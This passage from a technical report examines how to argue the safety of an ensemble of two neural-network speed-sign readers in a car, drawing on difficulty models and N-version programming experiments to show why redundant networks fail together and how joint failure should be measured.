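Here p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' error rates. The inequality holds however strongly their errors depend on each other, so claim 2 guarantees an upper limit on the pair's error rate. If each network misreads one sign in 100, that limit is also one in 100. To reach one in 10,000, the networks may give the same wrong answer on at most one of every 100 signs that each misreads. That whole 100-fold reduction has to come from claim 3.

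Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the steps from evidence to the six claims. Burton calls these steps a "leap of faith" that a developer should make as small as possible by combining several kinds of evidence.

### The requirement and the operating domain

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through claim 1 for a network that detects stop signs. They use the example to illustrate AMLAS, their six-stage method for building a safety case for a single learned component.

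Safety engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the engineers work out how many of those frames need a detection, and from what distance, given the car's maximum speed and worst-case braking. In the example, the network must detect the sign in its correct location in 95% of the frames taken when the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to less than 1% of frames and errors in position to 1.2 metres.

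The developers then translate these requirements into a measure they can use in training. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score for object detectors that accounts for missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The network has to keep this score throughout the operating domain, which they describe by four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations before excluding the impossible ones. To validate the requirements, experts review them, or engineers simulate a car whose component meets them and check whether it drives safely.

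These figures may not reflect the danger. A detector could meet the 95% requirement while missing a random 5% of frames, which would leave the car plenty of chances to see every sign. If each sign appears in equally many frames, it could also meet the requirement while missing every frame of one sign in 20, and the car would drive straight through the junction at that sign. Burton's list of possible safety requirements includes a maximum number of successive errors, which would rule out the second case. The combined score has a similar weakness, because a network could make up for more missed signs with better-placed boxes. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

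It is also hard to know whether the description of the domain is complete. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Adding a second sign reader can't narrow that gap, because both networks have the same specification. If nobody thought to include the electronic signs on motorway gantries, both networks may misread them, and if they agree, the wrong reading would look correct.

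### Each network on its own

For claim 2, AMLAS begins with the data, which should be relevant to the operating domain, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany although the car will drive in the UK. The developers remove signs that don't exist on UK roads and add synthetic images because too few show heavy rain. Removing German signs doesn't supply any missing British ones, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that the data are relevant rather than accept the claim alone.

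Developers then need test images that had no influence on training. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues make a separate assurance team responsible for these images. The team looks for rare and difficult cases and keeps the images from the developers until the final model exists. To test robustness, developers change the conditions step by step. For example, they can increase the density of simulated fog until the score drops below 0.90, then argue that fog in normal operation stays below that density. Formal verification can sometimes prove that disturbances below a certain size won't change the output, but Paterson and colleagues note that it doesn't yet scale to many industrial networks. Developers also have to repeat the tests on the car's own hardware, because storing weights at lower precision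 to fit a smaller computer can reduce accuracy.

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation of Neural Networks*, add evidence from inside the network. A network that classifies speed limit signs should recognise digits, so they looked for traces of the digit 3 in the intermediate outputs of a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy. In their best setup, the area they located overlapped the digit's true position with a score of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that the network represents the digit in some form, but it is weak evidence that the network bases its classifications on the right features.

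The most serious problem with claim 2 is that a test set designed to find faults gives a misleading error rate. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete and will tend to over-represent difficult cases. Suppose half the test images show fog, and a network misreads 4% of these and 0.5% of the others. Its error rate on the test set is 2.25%. If fog occurs at only 2% of the signs the car actually meets, the expected rate on the road is

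0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.57%

This correction requires the developer to know how common fog is, and how common every other condition that affects the network is. Burton points out that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for a task as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

A developer should therefore have two test sets, one full of difficult cases to find faults and one representative of the road to estimate rates. For an ensemble, both networks have to process the same images in each set so that the developer can also use the results for claim 3.

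### Joint failure, the combiner and shared causes

Burton provides the most usable published form for claim 3. He wrote it for any measure that catches a network's errors during operation, and he names redundant calculation as one such measure. The developer divides the errors into classes, such as missed objects, false detections and wrong labels. For each class k, two conditions must hold:

Eₖ ≥ VTₖ and OTₖ ≥ DCₖ

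Eₖ is a measured property of the network, such as its accuracy, and VTₖ is its target. OTₖ is the share of errors in the class that the operational measure catches, and DCₖ is the share it needs to catch. If both conditions hold for every class, the developer infers that the whole system's failure rate is acceptable. For the sign readers, getting from one error in 100 to one in 10,000 requires catching 99% of wrong labels. The pair with shared errors catches 70%, so it fails.

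The division into classes matters because a comparison can work well for one type of error and badly for another. If neither network detects a sign, both output "no sign" and the combiner finds no disagreement to flag. Burton considers missed objects harder to catch afterwards than false detections, and suggests more complex measures that use alternative algorithms and inputs, such as checking a camera image against radar. His excerpt from an analysis of a pedestrian detector lists comparison with sensor data as a measure against missed pedestrians, but no operational measure against wrong labels. Wrong labels are the main concern for a sign reader, and radar can't check them because it can't read the number on a sign.

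Evidence for claim 3 is also inherently scarce. If the networks give the same wrong answer only once in 10,000 signs, a test on 10,000 signs will contain about one example, and finding none would prove little. Developers can try to strengthen the evidence with a probability model of how the networks' errors depend on each other, but then they need to justify the model too.

Claim 4 is the part of the tree where conventional methods work best. The comparison is ordinary code, and a reviewer can check that it never passes on a reading when the two inputs differ. Before comparing two readings, though, the combiner has to determine whether they refer to the same sign. Object detectors draw boxes around what they find, so the combiner needs a threshold for how much two boxes must overlap, which engineers have to choose by judgement.

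A reviewer should worry more about what happens after the combiner withholds a reading. In the example with shared errors, this happens for 130 signs in 10,000. If the car keeps driving at an earlier limit of 120 because the networks disagreed about a 60, it is no safer than a car that misread the sign. Braking suddenly isn't safe either, because an unexpected stop can cause a rear-end collision, as Paterson and colleagues explain. The safe response depends on the car, the traffic and the other information available, so no analysis of the networks alone can establish claim 4.

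Claim 5 is difficult to support because the developer must show that something does not exist. The analysts can only rule out the shared causes they think of. Some sharing is also unavoidable, since both sign readers use the same camera. The developer has to show that this sharing does little harm, for example by putting dirt on the lens or pointing the camera into the sun, and counting how often the networks give the same wrong answer.

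Efficient development practices can add to the shared causes. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from the weights of an existing perception network for an autonomous truck, which saves time and computing costs. This is sensible for a single network, but two ensemble members that start from the same weights may inherit the same weaknesses. Developers who follow AMLAS also train many candidate networks, find several that meet the requirements, and select one. An ensemble developer could keep two of these candidates with little extra work. The two would differ because training is partly random, but the case for claim 5 would be weak if they shared the same data, labels and starting weights.

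### Operation and retraining

Road conditions change, and developers update their networks, so a safety case that was sound at release can become wrong. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks during use whether a component still meets its requirements, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements are still suitable. They cite a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, whose developers had to revisit their hazard analysis after deployment. One new hazard was a correct diagnosis with too little of the affected tissue marked.

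For claim 6, the natural thing to monitor is how often the ensemble's members disagree. A sudden rise suggests that something has changed, such as the design of the signs. A steady rate is only weak evidence that the outputs are correct, because networks that make the same mistake don't disagree. To find these shared mistakes, the developer has to pay people to label a random sample of the signs on which the networks agreed.

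Retraining can hide the problem further. A developer may try to improve both networks by labelling the images on which they disagreed and adding them to both training sets. The networks may become more accurate but also more alike, so that disagreements fall faster than errors. Claim 3 is about the pair, so the developer has to repeat the joint test even after changing only one network.

Developers have few published safety cases to follow when linking safety claims to monitoring and governance during operation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 studies and found that at most 10% made this link.

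### What published patterns offer

Safety engineers often start from an argument pattern, a reusable diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. AMLAS is the most developed option for learned components, but it has no branch for ensembles. Its applications include a wildfire alert system and pedestrian emergency braking.

A developer could adapt AMLAS to an ensemble in two ways. The main claim in its first pattern is that a component, whose name is left blank, satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The developer could write "the ensemble" in the blank, which works well for a claim about average performance because they can then test the ensemble as a single model. But the pattern has no place for evidence about how the members' errors are related. Alternatively, the developer could complete the whole set of patterns once for each member. This supports claims 1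 and 2 well, but nothing connects the copies. Paterson and colleagues leave redundancy and recovery to the design of the wider system, and recommend combining AMLAS with other guidance at that level, such as ISO 21448.

The earlier pattern by Picardi and colleagues is also for a single model, but they place it inside a larger argument, next to separate claims about integration, monitoring and updates. The combiner would fit under integration, and much of claim 6 under monitoring and updates. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* instead draws the boundary around the model and the conventional software that processes its inputs and outputs. A combiner would fit inside this boundary, but the paper leaves hardware faults and ordinary software faults to a separate argument, so a developer would have to divide claim 5 between the two arguments.

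Schwalbe and Schels's template includes a goal that developers properly prevent, detect and mitigate any remaining faults. An ensemble would belong under this goal, but they concentrate on another branch and don't develop this one. The parallel arrangement that Thomas and Conrad suggest for trains comes closer, but it lacks the argument that claim 3 needs.

Two recent proposals have a broader scope. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) take a whole-system approach that covers AI from narrow components to general-purpose models. They emphasise context, traceability and effort in proportion to risk. A whole-system argument suits claims 4 and 5 better than a component-level one, because both the car's response to a withheld reading and the shared camera lie outside the individual networks.

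Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases, and offer four patterns for discovering a model's capabilities through evaluation, comparing risks without a known correct answer, managing updates, and accepting risk below a threshold. None of the patterns is for ensembles, but the classification includes the "barrier argument", in which several independent safeguards stand between a system and harm. Their example is an automated content filter backed up by human review.

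The barrier argument can support claim 3 for two sign readers only if the developer adds test data on joint failures. Lee and colleagues place this argument among those that rely mainly on deduction and design documents. Design documents can prove that the car has two networks, but not that the second will catch the first one's errors.

Methods for supporting claims 3 to 5 exist, but a developer has to combine them. A reasonable combination would be AMLAS for each member, Burton's detection rates for the pair, and a dependent failure analysis from the functional safety standards for whatever the members share.

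### How a tidy tree can hide weak evidence

A developer could attach a document to every claim in the tree and still have a poor safety case. Templates may increase this risk, because a filled-in template looks complete. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

The review by Lee and colleagues suggests that the concern is realistic. They found that safety cases often include the claim that a system is no worse than some baseline, without establishing how safe the baseline is. Many also don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence should be. Burton blames a split between two research communities. He argues that safety engineers have published argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine learning researchers have improved individual metrics without showing that the improvements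 make systems acceptably safe.

One response is to write the doubts into the safety case. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method from 2011 in which engineers keep a separate confidence argument alongside the safety argument. They mark each point in the diagram where a reader has to trust that the context is valid, that the evidence is sound, or that the lower claims support the higher one. For each point, they give reasons for the trust, list the remaining doubts, and explain why these are small enough to accept.

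Picardi and colleagues put six of these marks on their short diagram, covering the operating environment, requirements, model, development data, test data and test results. For two sign readers, the most important mark would be a seventh, on the step from the test results to claim 3. A doubt recorded there might be that the test set contained only a few dozen faded signs, which the developer could answer by collecting more. By contrast, Paterson and colleagues leave the confidence arguments about context out of the AMLAS diagrams to keep the pattern clear. That is understandable in a textbook example, but a real safety case needs those arguments.

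Some researchers have tried to calculate confidence in the whole argument, using Bayesian and other methods. The results depend on subjective estimates for the individual parts and on how the doubts about those parts are related. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six claims. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The doubts probably overlap, because a single unrepresentative test set would undermine both claims 2 and 3.

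A precise measurement can create false confidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* separates uncertainty about a measured value from uncertainty about whether the value is relevant to the claim. A large test might measure a sign reader's error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but on roads unlike those the car will use.

A sceptic can also question confidence arguments, because they too consist of claims and evidence. The developers who write them choose which doubts to list, so an outside assessor is better placed to notice an omission. For an ensemble used as a failure detector, the assessor could start by asking how often both networks gave the same wrong output on the same test set.

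## Why networks fail on the same inputs, and how this is measured

Software engineers studied why redundant programs fail on the same inputs long before neural networks were used in cars. In N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on every input, and a vote decides the output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions fail together even if the teams never communicate. Their argument applies to trained networks with little change.

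### Some inputs are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee treat the development of a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for the specification. For each input x, they define θ(x), which later authors call the difficulty function, as the proportion of this population that fails on x. For neural networks, the population could be all the networks that one training procedure might produce from different random starting weights. If three in ten of these networks would misread a certain snow-covered sign, then θ = 0.3 for that sign.

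The joint failure rate follows in three steps:

1. A randomly drawn version fails on x with probability θ(x). Averaging over the inputs that the system meets in use gives the version's expected failure rate, E[θ].
2. Two separately drawn versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the draws are independent. Averaging over the inputs gives the joint failure rate, E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

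The term (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate that statistical independence predicts. A variance is never negative, so on average the versions fail together at least that often. The actual rate equals the prediction only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Suppose one sign in 30 is hard, each network misreads a hard sign with probability θ = 0.3, and no network misreads the other signs. Each network then fails on 0.3/30, or 1%, of signs. Two networks both fail on 0.3²/30, or 0.3%, of signs, which is 30 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all signs. The networks do err independently on any given hard sign. But if network A fails, the sign must be hard, so the probability that network B also fails rises from 1% to 30%.

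Two networks can fail together more often than independence would predict, even though nothing passes between them. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

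Versions can fail together much more often than independence predicts even when every input is fairly easy, because the excess depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A single version fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. Two versions fail together on about 6 in a million, while independence would predict about 4 in 100 million. A majority vote among five versions reduces the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders of magnitude under independence. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

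Voting helps even less with the hard signs above. A majority vote of three networks is wrong on 0.72% of signs, compared with 1% for a single network and 0.03% for a vote of three networks that fail independently. If more than half of the population fails on an input, voting increases the error rate. At θ = 0.6, a single network is wrong 60% of the time and a vote of three is wrong 64.8%. Faded signs that a labelling team has consistently mislabelled could easily be inputs of this kind.

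The relevant population also depends on what the members share. If two networks learn from the same images, the population contains only networks trained on those images. Suppose that half the datasets a team might collect lack a certain type of sign, and that a network misreads that type exactly when its dataset lacks it. The probability that two networks both misread it is 0.25 if their datasets are collected separately and 0.5 if they share one.

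Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently. This assumption is reasonable for separate signs but not for successive camera frames, because a car driving into low sun meets many hard frames in a row.

### Using two development methods

Developers can try to avoid shared difficulty by building the members in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and a pair with one version from each method fails jointly at the rate

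E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If it is negative, which Littlewood and Miller describe as theoretically possible, the pair fails together less often than it would if their failures were independent.

A modified version of the sign example shows how different two methods must be to match the independent joint failure rate. Methods A and B each have trouble with one sign in 30, again with θ = 0.3. If the same signs are hard for both, the joint failure rate is 0.3%, as before. If half the hard signs are the same, it is 0.15%, which is still 15 times the independent rate. The joint rate equals the independent rate only when the methods share one in 30 of their hard signs, and it is lower only when they share fewer.

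*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about generative models that write and check software, uses an inequality of Chebyshev's to show that the covariance can't be negative if a single underlying difficulty drives both functions, so that both rise or stay level as it increases. Snow cover probably works like this, because covering more of the sign makes it harder to read for any network that uses the same camera. Negative covariance requires inputs that one method handles unusually badly and the other unusually well. Such inputs could exist for sensors with different weaknesses, but snow would hide the digits from both networks if each used a camera.

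Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, apply the theory to neural networks. They list three conditions under which different design choices should reduce joint failure: the choices are logically unrelated, the failures from each choice have different causes, and no method is better than the others. They also write that methods with different difficulty functions will have negatively correlated failures. This is too strong, because two functions can differ on every input and still be positively correlated.

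A second method has some advantage even when the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, a mixed pair's joint failure rate is at most the average of the rates for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. A mixed pair can still be worse than two versions from the better method, which is why the third condition matters. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that need only one correct version. For a majority vote among three, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can verify in practice.

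These conditions are harder to check for networks than for programs. A programmer decides how to compare two angles, and a reviewer can read that decision in the code. Rosales and colleagues point out that in deep learning such choices result from the architecture, the data and the optimisation method, so there is no explicit decision to review.

Debugging can also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the difficulty models to versions that improve through testing, and examines the trade-off between more reliable versions and a possible loss of diversity. Networks could lose diversity in the same way if developers retrain them all on the same errors.

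### What the software experiments found

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's (1986) *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same Pascal program, which read simulated radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every program got a different set of tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults.

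Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program. Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

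Separating the teams did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them.

Two of the faults show that programs sharing a mistake may fail together rarely or often. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. This caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but two or more of the programs failed together because of it only eight times. In the other case, programmers checking whether three points lay on a line forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. One program failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.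 An analyst who only lists common causes would treat the two faults alike, although the second is much more damaging to a redundant system.

Redundancy still helped. Based on the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in a million, while an average pair failed together about 13 times in a million. That is a 54-fold improvement, but it would have been about 1,900-fold if the programs had failed independently.

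van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, had far more material. They analysed 36,123 programs for a single specification, using both difficulty models. The programs came from an online programming competition, which invited people all over the world to submit solutions and checked them automatically. van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on more than 2.5 million programs from the same site, for over 1,500 problems. Bloomfield and colleagues plotted the results of van der Meulen and Revilla alongside those of Knight and Leveson, and concluded that a diverse pair improves the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average.

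That average is a poor basis for a safety claim about a particular pair. In Knight and Leveson's data, the least reliable program failed 9,656 times but shared only 15 failures with another that failed 1,149 times, close to the 11 expected by chance. The pair with 323 shared failures did much worse. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also concludes that it remains difficult to say how reliable a given diverse system is. It finds clear evidence that diversity increases reliability, but no agreement on how much.

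It is also uncertain whether requiring teams to work differently solves the problem. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* used a large population of programs to test rules that require versions to differ, and describes the rules' effectiveness as an open question.

Critics can object that Knight and Leveson's subjects were students who wrote programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson reply that most industrial projects could afford to duplicate only small, critical parts. They say their result may not extend to other applications and doesn't show N-version programming to be useless, but they advise waiting for more evidence for systems where failure could endanger lives.

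### Programs written by AI models

AI models now make it practical to write many versions of a program, so researchers have repeated these experiments on a larger scale. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

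Their results also show that an average can hide bad cases. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote among three programs failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, which is worse than the average single program. A developer who picked three programs without testing them together would not know which kind of group they had.

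The two studies disagree about the cause of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought that none of them came from unclear requirements, because an earlier project had already exposed the problems in the specification. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared faults they found to parts of the same specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. This matters for a safety case because clearer requirements can remove an ambiguity, but they can't make the geometry easier or a snow-covered sign more legible.

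Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve AI models wrote programs in five languages for 224 competition problems, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, and ran the rest on normal inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On normal inputs, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, 72% did.

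They also introduced a measure called redundancy effectiveness:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of the members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of the members)

An effectiveness of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it brought no improvement. Reliability here is the share of problems for which a program, or a vote, passes every test. It rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so the two extra programs hardly improved it. When all the programs came from the same AI model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 with three and 0.24 with five.

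The same ratio, applied to single inputs, is 0.29 for the hard signs in the earlier example, where voting reduced the error rate from 1% to 0.72% and independent failures would have reduced it to 0.03%. The example assumes only that some signs are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues calculate their independent baseline as if all the tests for a problem were equally hard, although they analyse edge cases separately to reduce the effect. Part of the shortfall they measure therefore comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. That part is a real loss of reliability, but it would appear even if the AI models had nothing in common.

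Changing the AI model made more difference than changing the language, and changing the prompt had almost no effect. The best combination, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97. A developer who compares an ensemble only with the average of its members would miss this.

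The researchers also examined about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's values were arranged. Programs that fail on different inputs in a test can therefore share a flaw that would make them fail together on other inputs.

Competition problems have precise specifications and a single correct answer, so Nogueira and colleagues expect larger software to show even less independence. How far the figures apply to image recognition is uncertain. A program can fail because its author misunderstood geometry, whereas a network that reads signs often fails because the image contains too little information or the training data included too few similar examples. The difficulty model allows for all of these causes, but θ has to be estimated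 from tests on the networks themselves.

### Measuring joint failure in a pair

Suppose that a developer tests two sign readers on the same 100,000 signs and counts four outcomes:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 98,300 | 700 |
| **A wrong** | 700 | 300 |

Each network misreads 1,000 signs, or 1%. The earlier example with one hard sign in 30 would produce these numbers on average. Researchers summarise such a table in several ways. In the formulas below, a is the number of signs that both networks read correctly, b the number that only A misreads, c the number that only B misreads, d the number that both misread, and n the total.

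- **Double-fault rate**, d/n: the share of all inputs on which both are wrong. Here it is 0.3%.
- **Disagreement**, (b + c)/n: the share on which exactly one is wrong. Here it is 1.4%.
- **Q-statistic**, (ad − bc)/(ad + bc): a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 under independence. Here it is 0.967.
- **Error correlation**, (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)): the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each network scored 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.293.
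- **Share of A's failures that B shares**, d/(b + d). Here it is 30%.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a coincident-failure ratio, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the two sign readers, this ratio is 0.3% / 0.01% = 30.

Although the Q-statistic and the correlation use the same numerator, a Q of 0.967 suggests that the networks are nearly identical, while a correlation of 0.293 suggests only a mild association. The double-fault rate measures how often both networks are wrong on the same input, which neither of the other two figures does. It can be used directly in the safety argument as an upper limit on the rate of wrong readings passed on.

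If B also fails on 30% of the inputs where A fails, comparing their outputs gives a diagnostic coverage of at least 70% for A's errors. The percentage of B's failures that A shares can be different. If B were much less accurate than A, for example, B might share most of A's failures while A shared few of B's.

All these figures also depend on which signs the developer tests. If the developer uses only the 3,333 or so hard signs from the 100,000, the networks still fail together on 300 and each fails alone on 700, but both read only about 1,633 correctly. The double-fault rate rises to 9%, while Q and the correlation drop to almost exactly zero. The networks now look independent, although they looked strongly dependent on the full set. Low correlation on a set of difficult images therefore doesn't justify multiplying the networks' overall error rates.

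Developers should report the counts separately for conditions such as fog, snow and glare, as well as for the whole operating domain. If most joint failures occur in snow, the overall rate of 0.3% is a poor estimate of the risk on a snowy road. Developers can also use the separate counts to decide whether to add training images of snow, change the sensor or restrict where the car may use the function.

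The counts also stop applying when a network changes. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified computer traffic as clean or as an attack, which raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. However, the retrained network misclassified 784 items that it had previously classified correctly, about 0.46% of the 170,603 items in the test set. That is more than the double-fault rate of the sign readers. If another network in an ensemble was already wrong on some of those items, retraining would have turned single failures into joint ones. Bloomfield and colleagues found such "regression faults" in ensembles too, even though the average results improved.

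### Why overall disagreement misleads

Two networks can disagree more often simply because they make more mistakes, so disagreement is not a direct measure of diversity. Each hypothetical pair below was tested on 100,000 signs, and the two networks in a pair have the same error rate.

| Pair | Error rate of each network | Only one wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement | Q | Correlation | Failures shared |
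|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign readers above | 1% | 1,400 | 300 | 1.4% | 0.967 | 0.293 | 30% |
| Independent networks | 1% | 1,980 | 10 | 1.98% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Less accurate networks | 2.6% | 4,000 | 600 | 4.0% | 0.869 | 0.210 | 23% |
| More accurate networks | 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 0.18% | 0.984 | 0.099 | 10% |

The less accurate pair looks more diverse than the original sign readers by every measure in the last four columns. Its members disagree more often, have a lower Q and correlation, and share a smaller proportion of their failures. Yet both of its networks are wrong twice as often. The more accurate pair has the lowest disagreement and the highest Q in the table, but its joint failure rate is as low as the independent pair's. A developer who chose members by disagreement would choose the worst pair, and one who chose by Q would reject the more accurate pair.

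Rosales and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They combined 14 image classifiers into all 364 possible groups of three and compared each ensemble with its own most accurate member on ImageNet, a standard image collection. Greater disagreement between members was associated with less improvement from combining them. With majority voting, most ensembles were less accurate than their best member. High disagreement often meant that a group contained weak networks.

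Disagreement still matters for availability. Relative measures, such as Q and correlation, can help engineers look for shared causes of failure if they compare pairs of networks with similar error rates on the same test set. For the safety claim, the developer needs the number of joint failures, split by whether the networks gave the same wrong answer.

### When the wrong answers match

The table of 100,000 signs records only whether each reading was right. Suppose that, of the 300 signs both networks misread, they give the same wrong speed limit on 200 and different wrong limits on 100. A combiner that passes on a reading only when the networks agree would pass on a wrong limit for 200 signs, or 0.2%, which is lower than the double-fault rate of 0.3%. It would withhold the reading on those other 100 signs and on the 1,400 that only one network misread, or 1.5% in total. This is slightly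 higher than the disagreement measure of 1.4%, which leaves out signs that both networks misread in different ways.

Matching errors can also make a majority vote wrong. If two of three networks read a 60 as an 80, they outvote the third. If one reads 80 and another 50 while the third correctly reads 60, there is no majority, and a combiner that requires one can withhold the reading.

How often two networks give the same wrong answer depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. If there are 11 possible wrong limits and each network picks one at random, they match on one joint failure in 11, or about 27 of the 300. Real errors are likely to match more often, because a faded 60 looks more like an 80 than like a 120. When there are only two possible outputs, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", two networks that are both wrong always give the same output. A developer who has shown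 that two sign readers usually differ when both are wrong therefore can't use that result for a pedestrian detector.

The software experiments leave this question partly open. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong, so two programs that failed on the same input may have been wrong in different places. Comparing all the results would have caught those cases. Ron and colleagues used the same definition of failure.

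Eckhardt and Lee counted both kinds of joint failure because they had in mind critical functions such as flight control, where they conservatively assumed that no backup could take over and the system could not simply stop. On that assumption, a detected failure is as serious as an undetected one, so the double-fault rate alone would understate the danger for a pair. When only one network misreads a sign, the system also has no answer, which brings the failure rate of the two sign readers to 1.7%, compared with 1% for a single network. If the car can safely do without a reading, only the matching errors, which occur on 0.2% of signs, count as unsafe.

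For quantities such as distance, developers must first decide what counts as a match. Suppose a vehicle is 50 metres away and both networks are wrong by about 20 metres. If one estimates 30 metres and the other 70, the comparison reveals a problem. If they estimate 69 and 71, a combiner that accepts differences of up to five metres treats them as agreement, and the system overestimates the distance by about 20 metres. A test report for such networks has to record the size and direction of the errors, since two estimates that are wrong in the same direction are most likely to pass the comparison.

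## Ways of making the networks differ

Claim 5 in the safety case for the two sign readers is that nothing the networks share defeats their diversity. They could share the chance effects of one training run, gaps in the training images, labelling errors, pretrained weights, a camera, training software, a processor and a specification. Developers can vary most of these, but each technique addresses only some of them.

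### Random starts

A network's weights begin as small random numbers, and the training algorithm usually processes the images in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. If a developer repeats the training with a different seed, the new network has different weights and makes slightly different errors. This technique takes the least work because it needs no new data or design.

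Training each network with a different seed helps only with errors that depend on the seed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates these from errors that come from the training sample. If one seed in five makes a network misread a certain sign, three networks with different seeds all misread it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if the training images contain no sign of that type, nearly every seed may lead to the same mistake.

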